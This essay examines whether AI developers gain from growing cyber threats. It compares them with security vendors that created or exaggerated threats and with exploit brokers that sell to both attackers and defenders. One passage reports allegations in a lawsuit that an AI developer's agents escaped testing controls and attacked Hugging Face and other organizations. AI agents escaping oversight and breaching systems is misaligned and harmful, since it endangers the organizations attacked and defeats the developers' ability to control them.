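Even a competitive seller that makes only a modest profit on each sale may gain from a growing threat, because it can bring new customers. A smaller company with $1 million at stake would value the product at $20,000 before the threat grows and $60,000 after. If the price is between those two figures, the company starts buying only when the threat grows.

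The developers' market power looks real but limited. GPT-5.5 caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks on some tests, although Mythos Preview stayed well ahead on others. In June, security experts and executives asked the US government to lift export controls on Anthropic's newest models. ChatAI's *Cybersecurity Experts Warn Anthropic AI Ban Could Weaken U.S. Defenses* reports that they called the models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories had a reason to make the models sound ordinary because they wanted the restrictions lifted, but many also reported using other models every day for the same work.

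Gated access limits competition. A defender that has passed one developer's vetting can't switch to the other's strongest model until it passes that developer's vetting too. Both developers also learn a good deal about their customers, and that information could be worth money.

*Security Pricing as Enabler of Cyber-Insurance* (Pal, Golubchik and colleagues, 2016) models a security seller that knows who is connected to whom and how much each customer invests in security. In the model, one customer's protection also benefits the people it communicates with. The seller sets each customer's unit price according to its position in the network, and customers with many well-connected contacts pay more. In simulations, this pricing raised a monopoly seller's profit margin by up to about 25 percent. Sellers with a few competitors still gained up to about 18 percent.

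Competition among a few firms may therefore leave room for this kind of pricing. But Pal and colleagues wanted a way to fund cyber-insurance and did not study a seller that affects the threat. There is also no sign that Anthropic or OpenAI sets prices by how exposed a customer is. Both publish prices per token, and OpenAI gives its largest discounts to governments and essential services with small budgets, which is nearly the opposite of charging the most frightened customers the most.

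### Whether liability, reputation and regulation cancel the gain

A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have little reason to welcome a more dangerous world. The break-in at Hugging Face has become the first large test of this.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

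California is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the practices. The state also argues that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. In the model above, that cost is the buyer's burden, and an order to give up profits would directly reduce the seller's gain.

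OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. California still has to prove its allegations, including that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

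Even a complete win for California would cover only attacks by OpenAI's own agents, which investigators could trace to the company. It wouldn't cover attacks by criminals who use a released model, or the general rise in attacks as the capability spreads. A hospital that is hacked will rarely be able to show which model the attacker used, let alone that the attack would have failed without it. A court would also have trouble working out which of OpenAI's profits came from risky testing.

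The suit may discourage developers from exaggerating threats. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer's public warnings therefore give future plaintiffs evidence that it knew the risk, which could also discourage honest warnings.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after a group of states had demanded answers from the company. A nonprofit has filed a separate suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

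The harm to OpenAI's reputation is harder to see. The company disclosed the break-in on July 21, and by September 3 it had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for its access program. Many had probably joined before July, so the total is weak evidence, but customers did not desert the program. Some may even have taken the break-in as proof that the models were powerful and that their own organizations needed protection quickly.

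Regulation has already cost Anthropic sales. The news agency UNB reports that when the US government imposed its export-control order in June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and argued that the security concerns did not justify the restrictions. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos 5 because of the model's hacking ability. The two positions are compatible, since a model can be too dangerous to release to everyone but safe enough for vetted users. But the episode shows that a developer cannot control how governments respond to its warnings.

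The argument is therefore strongest while a developer has a clear lead and when nobody can trace the harm back to the developer. Those conditions applied to Anthropic for some weeks in the spring of 2026. They apply less well to a market where two sellers are similar and one of them is in court.

### When protection moves the attack elsewhere

The model so far covers one buyer at a time. But attackers choose among many targets, so a company that protects itself may just divert them to another company.

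Suppose two companies each have $10 million at stake, and one attacker goes after whichever is easier to break into. The attacker has a 10 percent chance of success at the first company and a 9 percent chance at the second, so it attacks the first, whose expected loss is $1 million. If the first company buys a product that cuts the attacker's chance there to 4 percent, the attacker moves to the second company, whose expected loss rises from zero to $900,000.

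The first company would have paid up to $1 million for this product, but the product has reduced the two companies' combined expected loss by only $100,000. The other $900,000 of its value to the first company comes from the attacker moving to the second. The second company now has a good reason to buy the product too, so the first sale helps the seller make the next one.

Bono argues that companies in this position spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks. Sharing matters a great deal in his formal model. If an organization has ten separate places to attack, a fixed capacity to process warning signs, and no way to connect the signs from different places, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with a single place. Fully connecting the signs removes that increase, and even a link a tenth as strong lowers the factor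 from ten to about five.

Bono proves this only for a single organization. He acknowledges that his claims about many companies are an economic argument he has not formally derived. The argument seems plausible for criminals looking for easy money and less so for a government that wants to get into one particular ministry.

If Bono is right about sharing, a large developer could do some good, because it can see attacks on many customers and warn all of them. Seeing more attacks would also make the largest seller's product the best one and add to its market power.

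The effect also depends on what the product does. A tool that guards one company's network may divert attackers to other companies, though it can also protect that company's customers and suppliers, since break-ins can spread to them. A patch for shared software, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox, protects everyone who installs it. The seller has more financial incentive to guard networks one at a time, which can create new customers, than to fix shared code, which mostly helps people who pay it nothing.

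### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Anthropic's approach was like selling people a shelter from its own bomb. OpenAI sells a competing program, so Altman had a commercial reason to make Anthropic's warning look like marketing. His comparison is also about Anthropic's motive, and the threat could be real even if he is right about that motive.

Schneier, who doesn't run a competing AI company, made a more detailed criticism in May. He wrote that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release, so holding the model back "makes a virtue out of necessity." It could also raise the company's valuation, since Anthropic could hint at the model's capabilities without having to prove them.

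This adds a source of profit that the buyer's model leaves out, because an investor who believes Anthropic has a uniquely powerful model may pay more for its shares even if no customer buys protection. But Schneier did not conclude that the danger was invented. He called the truth "scary" and expected both attackers and defenders to use models like this one.

Schneier based part of his case on work by AISLE, a security company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE described testing small, cheap models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker take full control of a machine. All eight models found it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, less than a hundredth of Mythos Preview's price.

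The models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One small open model produced the whole chain of reasoning, another produced part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

These tests were much easier than the work Anthropic had reported. Fort gave the models only the relevant code and explained its context, so they did not have to search a whole operating system. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for.

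Fort himself published another weakness after a reader noticed it. He ran six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and three of them reported a flaw every time. Only one of the six was right in every run on both the original and repaired code. A tool that keeps reporting flaws in sound code would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms.

The small models also did not match Mythos on the exploit. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only 304, so Mythos split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort asked the small models how they would solve the problem, none proposed this. Several suggested other methods that looked plausible, but he did not test whether they worked.

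In a reply under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort objected that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's full system. He has better evidence for the full system. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that the system found three more FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished scanning the same code, and that FreeBSD confirmed them. This shows that Mythos missed flaws a rival could find, but not how many of Mythos's findings AISLE would have missed. AISLE also benefits if customers conclude that they don't need Anthropic's model.

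Anthropic said it held the model back because the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences and defenders should have them first. Tests by AISI support the first claim fairly well. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both simulated networks that AISI used at the time. AISI sells no access to Mythos and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

Anthropic therefore does not seem to have exaggerated what Claude Mythos could do. But any impression that only Anthropic had a model this capable would have been wrong within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level.

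It is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with blocks on dangerous requests, so there was at least one other option. Anthropic took a similar course with Fable 5 in June. It may have used the two months to improve its safeguards and give defenders time, or to find enough computing power, or both.

### The August open letter

On August 27, 2026, about five weeks after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with more than 100 other signatories. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, connects the letter's timing to AI models that had escaped from tests and breached several organizations. The letter warns that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months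 and that defenders have "a limited window" to prepare.

Many of the letter's signatories sell what it recommends. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the security vendor CrowdStrike, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). They urge the leaders of every organization to make cyber defense an immediate priority. They also ask governments to pay for defense at essential services and to expand trusted access programs, such as OpenAI's, faster. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced an expansion of its paid program under a title that ended "as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows," nearly the same phrase used in the letter.

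But Visa and Mastercard also signed the warning, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists banks and insurers among the signatories. Banks and card companies mostly buy protection, so an exaggerated threat would cost them money. Insurers are a mixed case because some sell policies against cyberattacks. The banks' and card companies' signatures are better evidence that the warning was sincere than the signatures of companies selling the tools.

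Some of the advice would also reduce the developers' sales. The signatories recommend cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones only for the hardest problems, which is close to what Fort had argued in April. They also ask AI companies to give significant funding to defenders with small budgets. OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment a week later.

The letter is weakest on the developers' own part in the threat. It doesn't mention Hugging Face. It asks AI companies to make agents traceable and to share what they learn about monitoring, but proposes no limits on how they test or release dangerous models. Its main remedy is to give defenders more AI. That may well be necessary, but it is also the one that most of the AI companies and security vendors that signed can charge for.

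### Telling an honest warning from a sales pitch

An honest developer and one that exaggerates the threat would both publish alarming examples, call for urgent action and offer a product that helps, so we can't tell them apart by these actions.

Ignoring such warnings would still be a mistake. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the research firm Forrester, describes AI companies' reports on attackers as marketing that also contains evidence nobody else has, because only these companies can see how attackers use their models. Forrester worries that security teams that dismiss the reports will be unprepared.

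Developers' warnings would be easier to check if they included forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. The prediction "far more widespread" in "the coming months" has no number or end date, so whoever made it can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. A developer could instead forecast how many AI-enabled break-ins at hospitals an independent body will confirm by a certain date. A company that regularly forecast too many would lose credibility.

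A fairer test could also settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and AISLE. An outside body would give Mythos and several cheaper models the same tools and budget, and have them search whole programs whose flaws nobody had published. It would count the real flaws, false reports and working exploits. If the cheaper models did nearly as well, defenders would have little reason to pay for the expensive one, even if the threat was real.

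Warnings that cost the company money deserve more trust. Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales only if it had the computing power to serve more customers, which its records from April would show. If it had plenty of spare capacity, Schneier's explanation that it lacked the computing power fails, and the safety reason looks much stronger. With no spare capacity, withholding the model cost Anthropic little and is weak evidence of its motive.

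The best evidence of whether a developer's warning is sincere would be its staff's private estimates of the danger. If those were much lower than the company's public estimates, the warning was probably a sales pitch; if they were higher, the company was playing the danger down. Outsiders rarely see such estimates, but California's suit could reveal OpenAI's, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents.

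## Security companies that created or exaggerated threats

People who sold protection had a financial interest in threats long before AI models could hack. Courts and regulators have examined whether some of them created or exaggerated those threats, and the evidence ranges from guilty pleas to an unsubstantiated rumor.

### Attacks by people who sold protection

The clearest case is Mirai, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices controlled by an attacker. In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Paras Jha admitted that he and others built it in 2016, mainly from internet-connected home devices, and it grew to more than 300,000 devices. The group used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which come from many machines at once. Jha admitted that they wanted to attack "business competitors," rent the botnet out, and extort "protection money" from hosting companies.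 In August 2016, while directing an attack on an American company, he contacted the company and demanded payment to stop.

Jha was also president of ProTraf Solutions, which sold protection from DDoS attacks. He founded it with Josiah White, who also pleaded guilty. The journalist Brian Krebs had publicly identified both men 11 months before their pleas came out. His site, KrebsOnSecurity (2017), reports that they would attack an organization and then either demand money or try to sell it protection. Jha has admitted the extortion, but the factual account in his plea does not mention ProTraf, so the evidence for the sales pitch is Krebs's reporting.

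The attacks on Rutgers University, where Jha was a student, fit that reporting. Jha pleaded guilty to repeatedly attacking the university's network between 2014 and 2016. According to Krebs, the attacker publicly taunted Rutgers and encouraged it to buy DDoS protection.

The Justice Department's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime* explains that Jha, White and a third man had cooperated extensively with the FBI. They received light sentences of five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service each, and the judge ordered restitution of $127,000.

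In 2025, US prosecutors charged people whose job was to help victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks victims' data until they pay. Kevin Martin negotiated ransoms for DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg worked for Sygnia, which helps clients respond to hacks. Both had pleaded guilty by the end of the year, according to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*. They and Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint negotiator, had used BlackCat ransomware against five American companies in 2023. CyberScoop reports that a medical company paid them nearly $1.3 million and the other four paid nothing.

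According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*, Martino also sold BlackCat's operators confidential information about the negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, so that the attackers could push for the largest possible ransom. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* reports that the five clients paid $75.25 million in total. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026, after Martin and Goldberg had each received four years.

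DigitalMint says it knew nothing about Martino's crimes. Even if that's true, its clients were worse off for having trusted it with their secrets.

### Scans that found a problem every time

Some companies sold protection by reporting infections they had not found. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against the retail chain Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, for $35 million. Office Depot stores offered free computer checks using a program called PC Health Check. The program asked whether the computer had any of four problems, such as frequent crashes or pop-ups, and then ran what looked like a scan. According to the FTC, if the customer had ticked any of the four boxes, the program reported signs of malware regardless of the scan and recommended repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

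According to the FTC, Office Depot told employees to turn at least half of its computer checks into sales and paid extra commissions to those who met weekly goals. One employee complained in 2012 about having to lie to customers "for our store to make a few extra dollars." The company stopped the checks only in late 2016, after a Seattle television station reported that stores were claiming to find malware on brand-new computers.

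The Miami Herald notes that Office Depot and Support.com neither admitted nor denied the charges, so the case is less firmly proven than Mirai. But the employee's complaint and the new computers are hard to explain unless the charges are true.

In a later case similar to PC Health Check, two companies in Cyprus, Restoro and Reimage, agreed to pay $26 million (FTC, 2024). The FTC alleged that they used fake Windows warnings to get people to run a scan, which typically reported serious problems whatever the state of the computer. The software to fix them cost between $27 and $58. Buyers then had to call a number to activate it, and the person who answered tried to sell them more.

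None of these four companies had to make anyone's computer less safe, because customers who could not check the scan had to trust the seller.

### The Michelangelo forecast

Michelangelo was a real computer virus, programmed to destroy data on infected machines on March 6, the artist's birthday. In early 1992, John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus software, became the press's main source on how far the virus had spread. Rosenberger's *Michelangelo fiasco* (1992) collected the estimates as they appeared.

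| Date in 1992 | Who gave the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 29 | John McAfee | About 6,000 reports of infection in the past year |
| February 11 | John McAfee | 5 million computers infected worldwide |
| February 21 | Central Point Software, a competitor of McAfee's | Up to 5 million, including 500,000 in the US |
| March 2 | John McAfee | More than 1 million |
| March 3 | Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | A quarter of US computers, or about 15 million |
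| March 6 | John McAfee | At least 10,000 actually hit |

The 5 million figure was hard to reconcile with McAfee's own data. Each of the 6,000 reports came from a site that might have had one infected machine or a hundred. Even at a hundred each, the total would be 600,000 machines. Some infections surely went unreported, but to reach 5 million they would have had to outnumber the reported ones by more than seven to one.

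A history of viruses from Stanford (2000) gives McAfee's prediction as a range, from 50,000 to 5 million. The low end was not absurd, and the press preferred the high end. But on March 2 McAfee himself told a national television audience that more than a million systems were infected.

When the day came, AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 computers. McAfee attributed the low damage partly to people's precautions. These surely prevented some damage, since more than 250,000 users had obtained a free removal program from Symantec alone, according to the company.

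We can test this explanation with Brunnstein's figures, which imply about 60 million computers in the US. If 500,000 of them were infected, a company with as many machines as AT&T should have had about 2,000 infections, and its staff would have had to remove nearly all of them in time. People who remove a virus know they found it, so many successful clean-ups should have produced many reports, but McAfee was getting about 120 a day worldwide in the last week before March 6.

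The forecast for the Michelangelo virus was badly wrong, but it is much less clear that anybody inflated it to sell software. The highest estimate came from Brunnstein, a university researcher. Peter Tippett, chairman of the antivirus company Certus, told reporters that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch the virus. CERT/CC (1992), a security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, had no antivirus product to promote but still advised every site to test for the virus before March 6.

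The best evidence of a commercial motive comes from Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant who called reporters about the virus. He admitted that he had partly hoped to bring in business, and said the calls had won him one client. Rosenberger also quotes an Associated Press reporter who complained that the press often failed to mention that many of the projections came from companies that stood to gain.

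### An allegation and a rumor

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab of sabotaging its rivals for years. They said it made other companies' products, including Microsoft's, flag harmless files as malicious, so that some of the products deleted or disabled important files on customers' machines. They also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he thought were copying his software (Reuters, carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*).

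An antivirus company could lead its rivals to flag harmless files as malicious. Antivirus companies share suspicious files and verdicts through VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many products. In an experiment that Kaspersky Lab publicized in 2010, ten harmless files appeared on VirusTotal with a Kaspersky verdict of "malicious." Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared them dangerous.

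Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign. It said the 2010 test was a single experiment with 20 harmless files, which it made public to show that companies were copying each other's verdicts. It also said it was a victim in 2012, when somebody uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms across the industry. Leading companies met privately in Berlin the next year to work out who was behind it, but according to Kaspersky they never found out.

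Boris Sharov, head of Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, gave some support to the innocent explanation. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar experiment and found the same copying, and he doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone. Sharov had no obvious wish to protect a rival, but he had a reason to defend experiments like his own.

The published evidence for sabotage rests on accounts from anonymous former employees, and the 2010 experiment shows only that Kaspersky knew how it could be done. Even if the allegation is true, it would show that Kaspersky harmed competitors, not that it created threats to sell protection from them.

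The accusation that antivirus companies write viruses is much older. In July 2016, a member of a mailing list for network operators recalled a former boss who was convinced that McAfee was writing viruses to stay in business. This is hearsay, and no case has turned up to support it. Antivirus companies also had little need to write viruses. By 1992, about six new ones were appearing every day, according to a Reuters report that Rosenberger quotes. The Virus Construction Set, released in 1991, let people make their own from a simple menu.

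In *cloudflare hosting a ddos service?*, Jha (2016) replied to the message containing the rumor about McAfee but ignored the rumor itself. He signed as president of ProTraf Solutions. He later admitted that, around the time of this reply, he wrote code for controlling the Mirai botnet.

### Protecting the sellers of attacks

The operators on that mailing list were arguing about Cloudflare, which shields websites from DDoS attacks. Jha wrote that almost all services selling such attacks used Cloudflare to protect their own websites.

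Krebs had made the same complaint in January 2015. *Spreading the Disease and Selling the Cure* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015) begins with Karim Rattani, a 21-year-old who worked on two attack services, known as "booters," and on a hosting company that promised protection from them. Payments for all three went to one Google Wallet account. When Krebs asked whether this was a conflict of interest, Rattani said it was "kind of" one, but that if his friend didn't sell the service, someone else would, which is also the usual defense of releasing a powerful AI model.

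Krebs also wrote about Cloudflare, which gave free protection to almost every booter (DDoS-for-hire service) online. He argued that most booters would go out of business without it, because they often attacked each other and paid protection was expensive. Cloudflare also sold protection from DDoS attacks, so every booter that survived helped create demand for its paid service.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, defended the company on grounds of neutrality. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that he had seen no sign of attack traffic leaving Cloudflare's network, which carried only the websites where customers ordered attacks. The company obeyed legal orders to take sites down, but it feared that singling out one type of content would gradually lead it into censorship. Some court orders required it to keep a site running. One forum for stolen credit cards that Cloudflare protected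 turned out to be an FBI trap.

The point about traffic is correct but irrelevant, because Krebs had never accused Cloudflare of sending the attacks. The worry about censorship is more serious, since a company that protects much of the web would have great power if it began to choose among lawful sites. But that worry is less convincing for booters, whose product is used to silence other people's websites. It became weaker still in December 2018, when US authorities took down a group of booters. A security researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that the action was based on the view that running a booter is illegal in itself.

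There is no evidence that Cloudflare protected booters to increase demand for its services, and the Justice Department thanked it for helping with the Mirai investigation. Still, a firm can profit from a threat it merely declines to act against. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't claim neutrality as Cloudflare did, because they already choose their customers and forbid particular uses.

### What kept the trade in check

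Antivirus companies had good reasons to respect the trade's norm against writing viruses. A company caught breaking it would lose its customers' trust and probably its rivals' cooperation. Companies relied on each other for samples because no single firm saw every new virus.

Sharing samples also made cheating less profitable. If a company released its own virus, rivals would soon have a copy and could detect it too, so the company would not be the only one selling a cure for long. Rivals could also study the code for clues to its author. But sharing had a weakness, because many companies accepted each other's verdicts without checking, as the VirusTotal experiments showed.

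Criminal and consumer protection law dealt with the worst conduct once somebody exposed it, often an outsider or staff, such as Krebs in the Mirai case and the Office Depot employees. Neither did much about exaggeration that sounded honest. Nobody in Rosenberger's account of the Michelangelo scare faced a penalty for a bad forecast.

Independent laboratories such as AV-Test and AV-Comparatives ran antivirus programs against collections of malware and published the scores, which could show buyers whether a product worked. But the scores depended heavily on the choice of test. Krebs wrote that many products blocked 99 percent of known threats, and that critics thought such tests revealed little about real attacks. A reader objected that the same laboratories also tested products on previously unknown samples, and that most caught only about 40 percent of them.

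Security vendors wanted a say in how testers worked, which led to a lawsuit. In early 2017, the testing company NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike argued that the test was faulty and incomplete and asked a court to block the report. According to TechTarget, the judge refused and NSS Labs published the report.

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members included both vendors and testers. AMTSO had adopted a voluntary testing standard that NSS Labs opposed, and NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott testers who did not follow it. According to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Multiple Cybersecurity Vendors*, NSS Labs also accused the vendors of threatening to withhold business from testers that voted against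 the standard. The law firm Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes that vendors could win such votes because they outnumbered testers in AMTSO.

In 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike, retracted its Falcon test results, and apologized. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* adds that NSS Labs had tested a copy of the software bought through a reseller. In August a judge dismissed its antitrust claims against the remaining defendants, partly because it had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, but allowed it to file a new complaint. NSS Labs did so in October and dropped the case on December 3, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec.

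No court therefore decided whether the boycott took place. NSS Labs (2019) ended the suit but remained free to sue again, and maintained that it had found evidence of a conspiracy when it filed. Both sides had valid concerns about testing. Vendors with a majority in a standards body can obstruct a critical tester, and a tester that gets a product wrong can seriously harm its vendor.

### What carries over to AI developers

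The comparison with Mirai mostly fails. Jha hid his connection to the attacks, and his botnet had no honest purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly announce that their models can hack, and general progress in coding would probably have produced such models even if nobody sold security products. Companies that sell exploits are a closer match. Antivirus companies risked scandal if they were caught secretly making threats, which did much to restrain them. That risk matters less for AI developers, who build the capability openly as part of their ordinary business.

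The problem of exaggeration is almost the same for AI developers. If a predicted wave of AI attacks fails to arrive, a developer can credit the precautions, as McAfee did with Michelangelo. Sometimes that will be true. The check that works for Michelangelo should work here too. Defenders can count the flaws they fix, and if they narrowly prevented a disaster, they should have a long list of serious flaws that attackers could have used.

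False reports of security flaws are, at least in principle, easier to catch when the product uses AI. A customer can run a model's exploit on a test system to see whether the flaw is real, which no Office Depot customer could do. But output-only products such as Claude Security don't give customers the exploit. Withholding it makes the product safer but removes the easiest proof that the customer needs the product. A company with good programmers can still check the code, but a small one may have to trust the product's rating.

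An employee of an AI developer could commit a crime much like Martino's by selling the developer's records of customers' unpatched flaws. This could do great damage even if the developer did nothing wrong.

Testers of AI models may be in a weaker position than NSS Labs, which could buy Falcon from a reseller after CrowdStrike objected. A tester that wants to measure a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did, needs the developer's cooperation, which the developer could refuse after an unflattering report. Published flaws can partly make up for this, as shared samples did for antivirus companies. Fort could run his tests of cheap models only because Anthropic had publicly described its showcase discoveries.

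## What exploit markets show about selling to both sides

Some companies that trade in software flaws have openly supplied attackers for years while also selling to defenders, whereas an antivirus company caught supplying attackers would have lost its customers. These companies sell knowledge of a vulnerability, and its price depends heavily on what the buyer plans to do with it.

### What each buyer pays for

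A software maker buys knowledge of a flaw through a bug bounty so that it can fix the flaw. A company that subscribes to an early-warning service wants protection for the weeks or months before the fix arrives. A police force or intelligence agency wants access to somebody's device. It loses that access when the software maker learns of the flaw and patches it, so it pays the seller to keep the flaw secret as well as for the exploit itself.

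Greenberg (2012) described the trade in exploits for Forbes in *Meet The Hackers Who Sell Spies The Tools To Crack Your PC*. According to the text carried by MacSurfer, an exploit that might earn a hacker $2,000 or $3,000 from a software company could earn 10 or even 100 times as much from spies and police. At the top of that range, a hacker who reported the flaw to the software's maker would give up nearly $300,000.

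Keeping the flaw secret puts other users of the software at risk. The agency may want to get into one suspect's phone, but the flaw stays open on every other phone that runs the same software, and anyone else who finds it can use it.

### Protecting subscribers first

The security company iDefense began buying flaws from outside researchers in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) followed in 2005, according to eWeek's *Private Software Flaw Sales Leave Dangerous Gaps in Security*. Both protected their own customers first and reported the flaws to the software's maker.

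The Register's *VeriSign snags iDefense for $40m* (2005) calls the iDefense program "controversial" because it rewarded hackers for reporting unpublished flaws. iDefense (2006) reported that the program handled 613 submissions in 2005 and disclosed 180 confirmed flaws. Accenture (2017) later bought the business from VeriSign to improve the threat intelligence it sells.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) now belongs to the security vendor TrendAI and still buys flaws. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, staff confirm each flaw and report it privately to the maker, which normally has 120 days to release a patch. Meanwhile, TrendAI writes filters that block attacks on the flaw and sends them to its customers. The filters are encrypted and come with only a vague description, so customers are protected without learning what the flaw is. If the maker misses the deadline, the ZDI may publish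 a limited warning. The ZDI promises never to resell flaws or use them in attacks.

TrendAI still benefits from slow patching, because its filters are worth most while nobody else has a fix, but the deadline limits that benefit. The ZDI also keeps a public list of pending cases that names each maker and gives the date the maker learned of the flaw, so outsiders can see how long each case has been open.

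### Keeping flaws for the attackers

The French company Vupen made the opposite choice. At a hacking contest in March 2012, its team broke the security of Google's Chrome browser. Vupen had declined to enter a separate contest in which Google paid $60,000 to hackers who explained their attacks in full. "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told Greenberg. He wanted to keep the exploit for Vupen's customers, which were government agencies.

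A million dollars was most of a year's revenue for Vupen. *Cyberwar's Secret Trade* (Gallagher, 2013) puts the company's 2011 revenue at about $1.2 million, with 86 percent from outside France. Vupen was willing to sell to more than 60 NATO members and partners, unless they were under export sanctions. Bekrar may have been showing off, but a company that sells secret exploits also has a sound business reason not to help Google fix the flaw behind one. Google could have used the explanation to close similar holes, which would have stopped other Vupen exploits from working.

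In one brochure, Vupen advertised both exploits for law enforcement and intelligence agencies and a "Threat Protection Program" for governments and large corporations. Subscribers to the program received reports on flaws that Vupen had found and the public did not know about, along with ways to reduce the risk. The most expensive level of this defensive product also included working exploits when available.

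The brochure describes both products as using undisclosed flaws that Vupen's own researchers had found. In a note on VUPEN's *Threat Protection Program*, Matthew Rice concludes that Vupen was selling the same flaws to companies for protection and to agencies for attack. That is plausible, but the brochure does not show that any particular flaw went to both. If one did, a company with Vupen's detection advice could have detected an attack by a police agency that was also Vupen's customer.

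The US National Security Agency also subscribed. Dark Reading's *NSA Contracted With Zero Day Vendor Vupen* quotes one expert's guess that the agency wanted to know what other governments could buy and to have exploits that nobody could trace to it. The first motive would give an agency a reason to pay even if it never used the exploits.

In 2015 Bekrar founded Zerodium, which published price lists for exploits, bought them from outside researchers and resold them mainly to government agencies in NATO countries. Its highest payout was about $2.5 million. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, this business had become less competitive by the mid-2020s. Apple and Google were updating their software faster, which shortened the time an exploit stayed useful, and richer buyers had entered the market. One was Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that announced a $30 million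 buying program in 2024, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026).

### Exodus and its two kinds of customer

Exodus Intelligence, an American company, most closely resembles the AI developers because it has knowingly sold similar information to defenders and attackers. Its co-founder Aaron Portnoy managed the ZDI before Exodus launched in 2012, according to Internet News' *Exodus Intel Emerges from Stealth* (2012).

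In 2015, Exodus gave the security vendor Fortinet details of a method for attacking the Firefox browser, and Fortinet updated its products to detect it. Motherboard's *Exploit Company Exodus Sold Firefox Zero Day Earlier This Year* (2016) reports, citing two people familiar with Exodus, that the company then sold a working Firefox exploit to a customer that wanted to use it in attacks. Fortinet confirmed that its detection rule would have caught that exploit. Fortinet's clients therefore had protection during 2016, but ordinary Firefox users had none until someone noticed the exploit in use and Mozilla patched the flaw in November.

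Selling to each kind of customer harmed the other. One of Motherboard's sources said of selling to both, "You're screwing them over." The exploit became less useful to the police as more defenders learned to detect the method, and each sale to an attacker added to the danger that defenders were paying to avoid.

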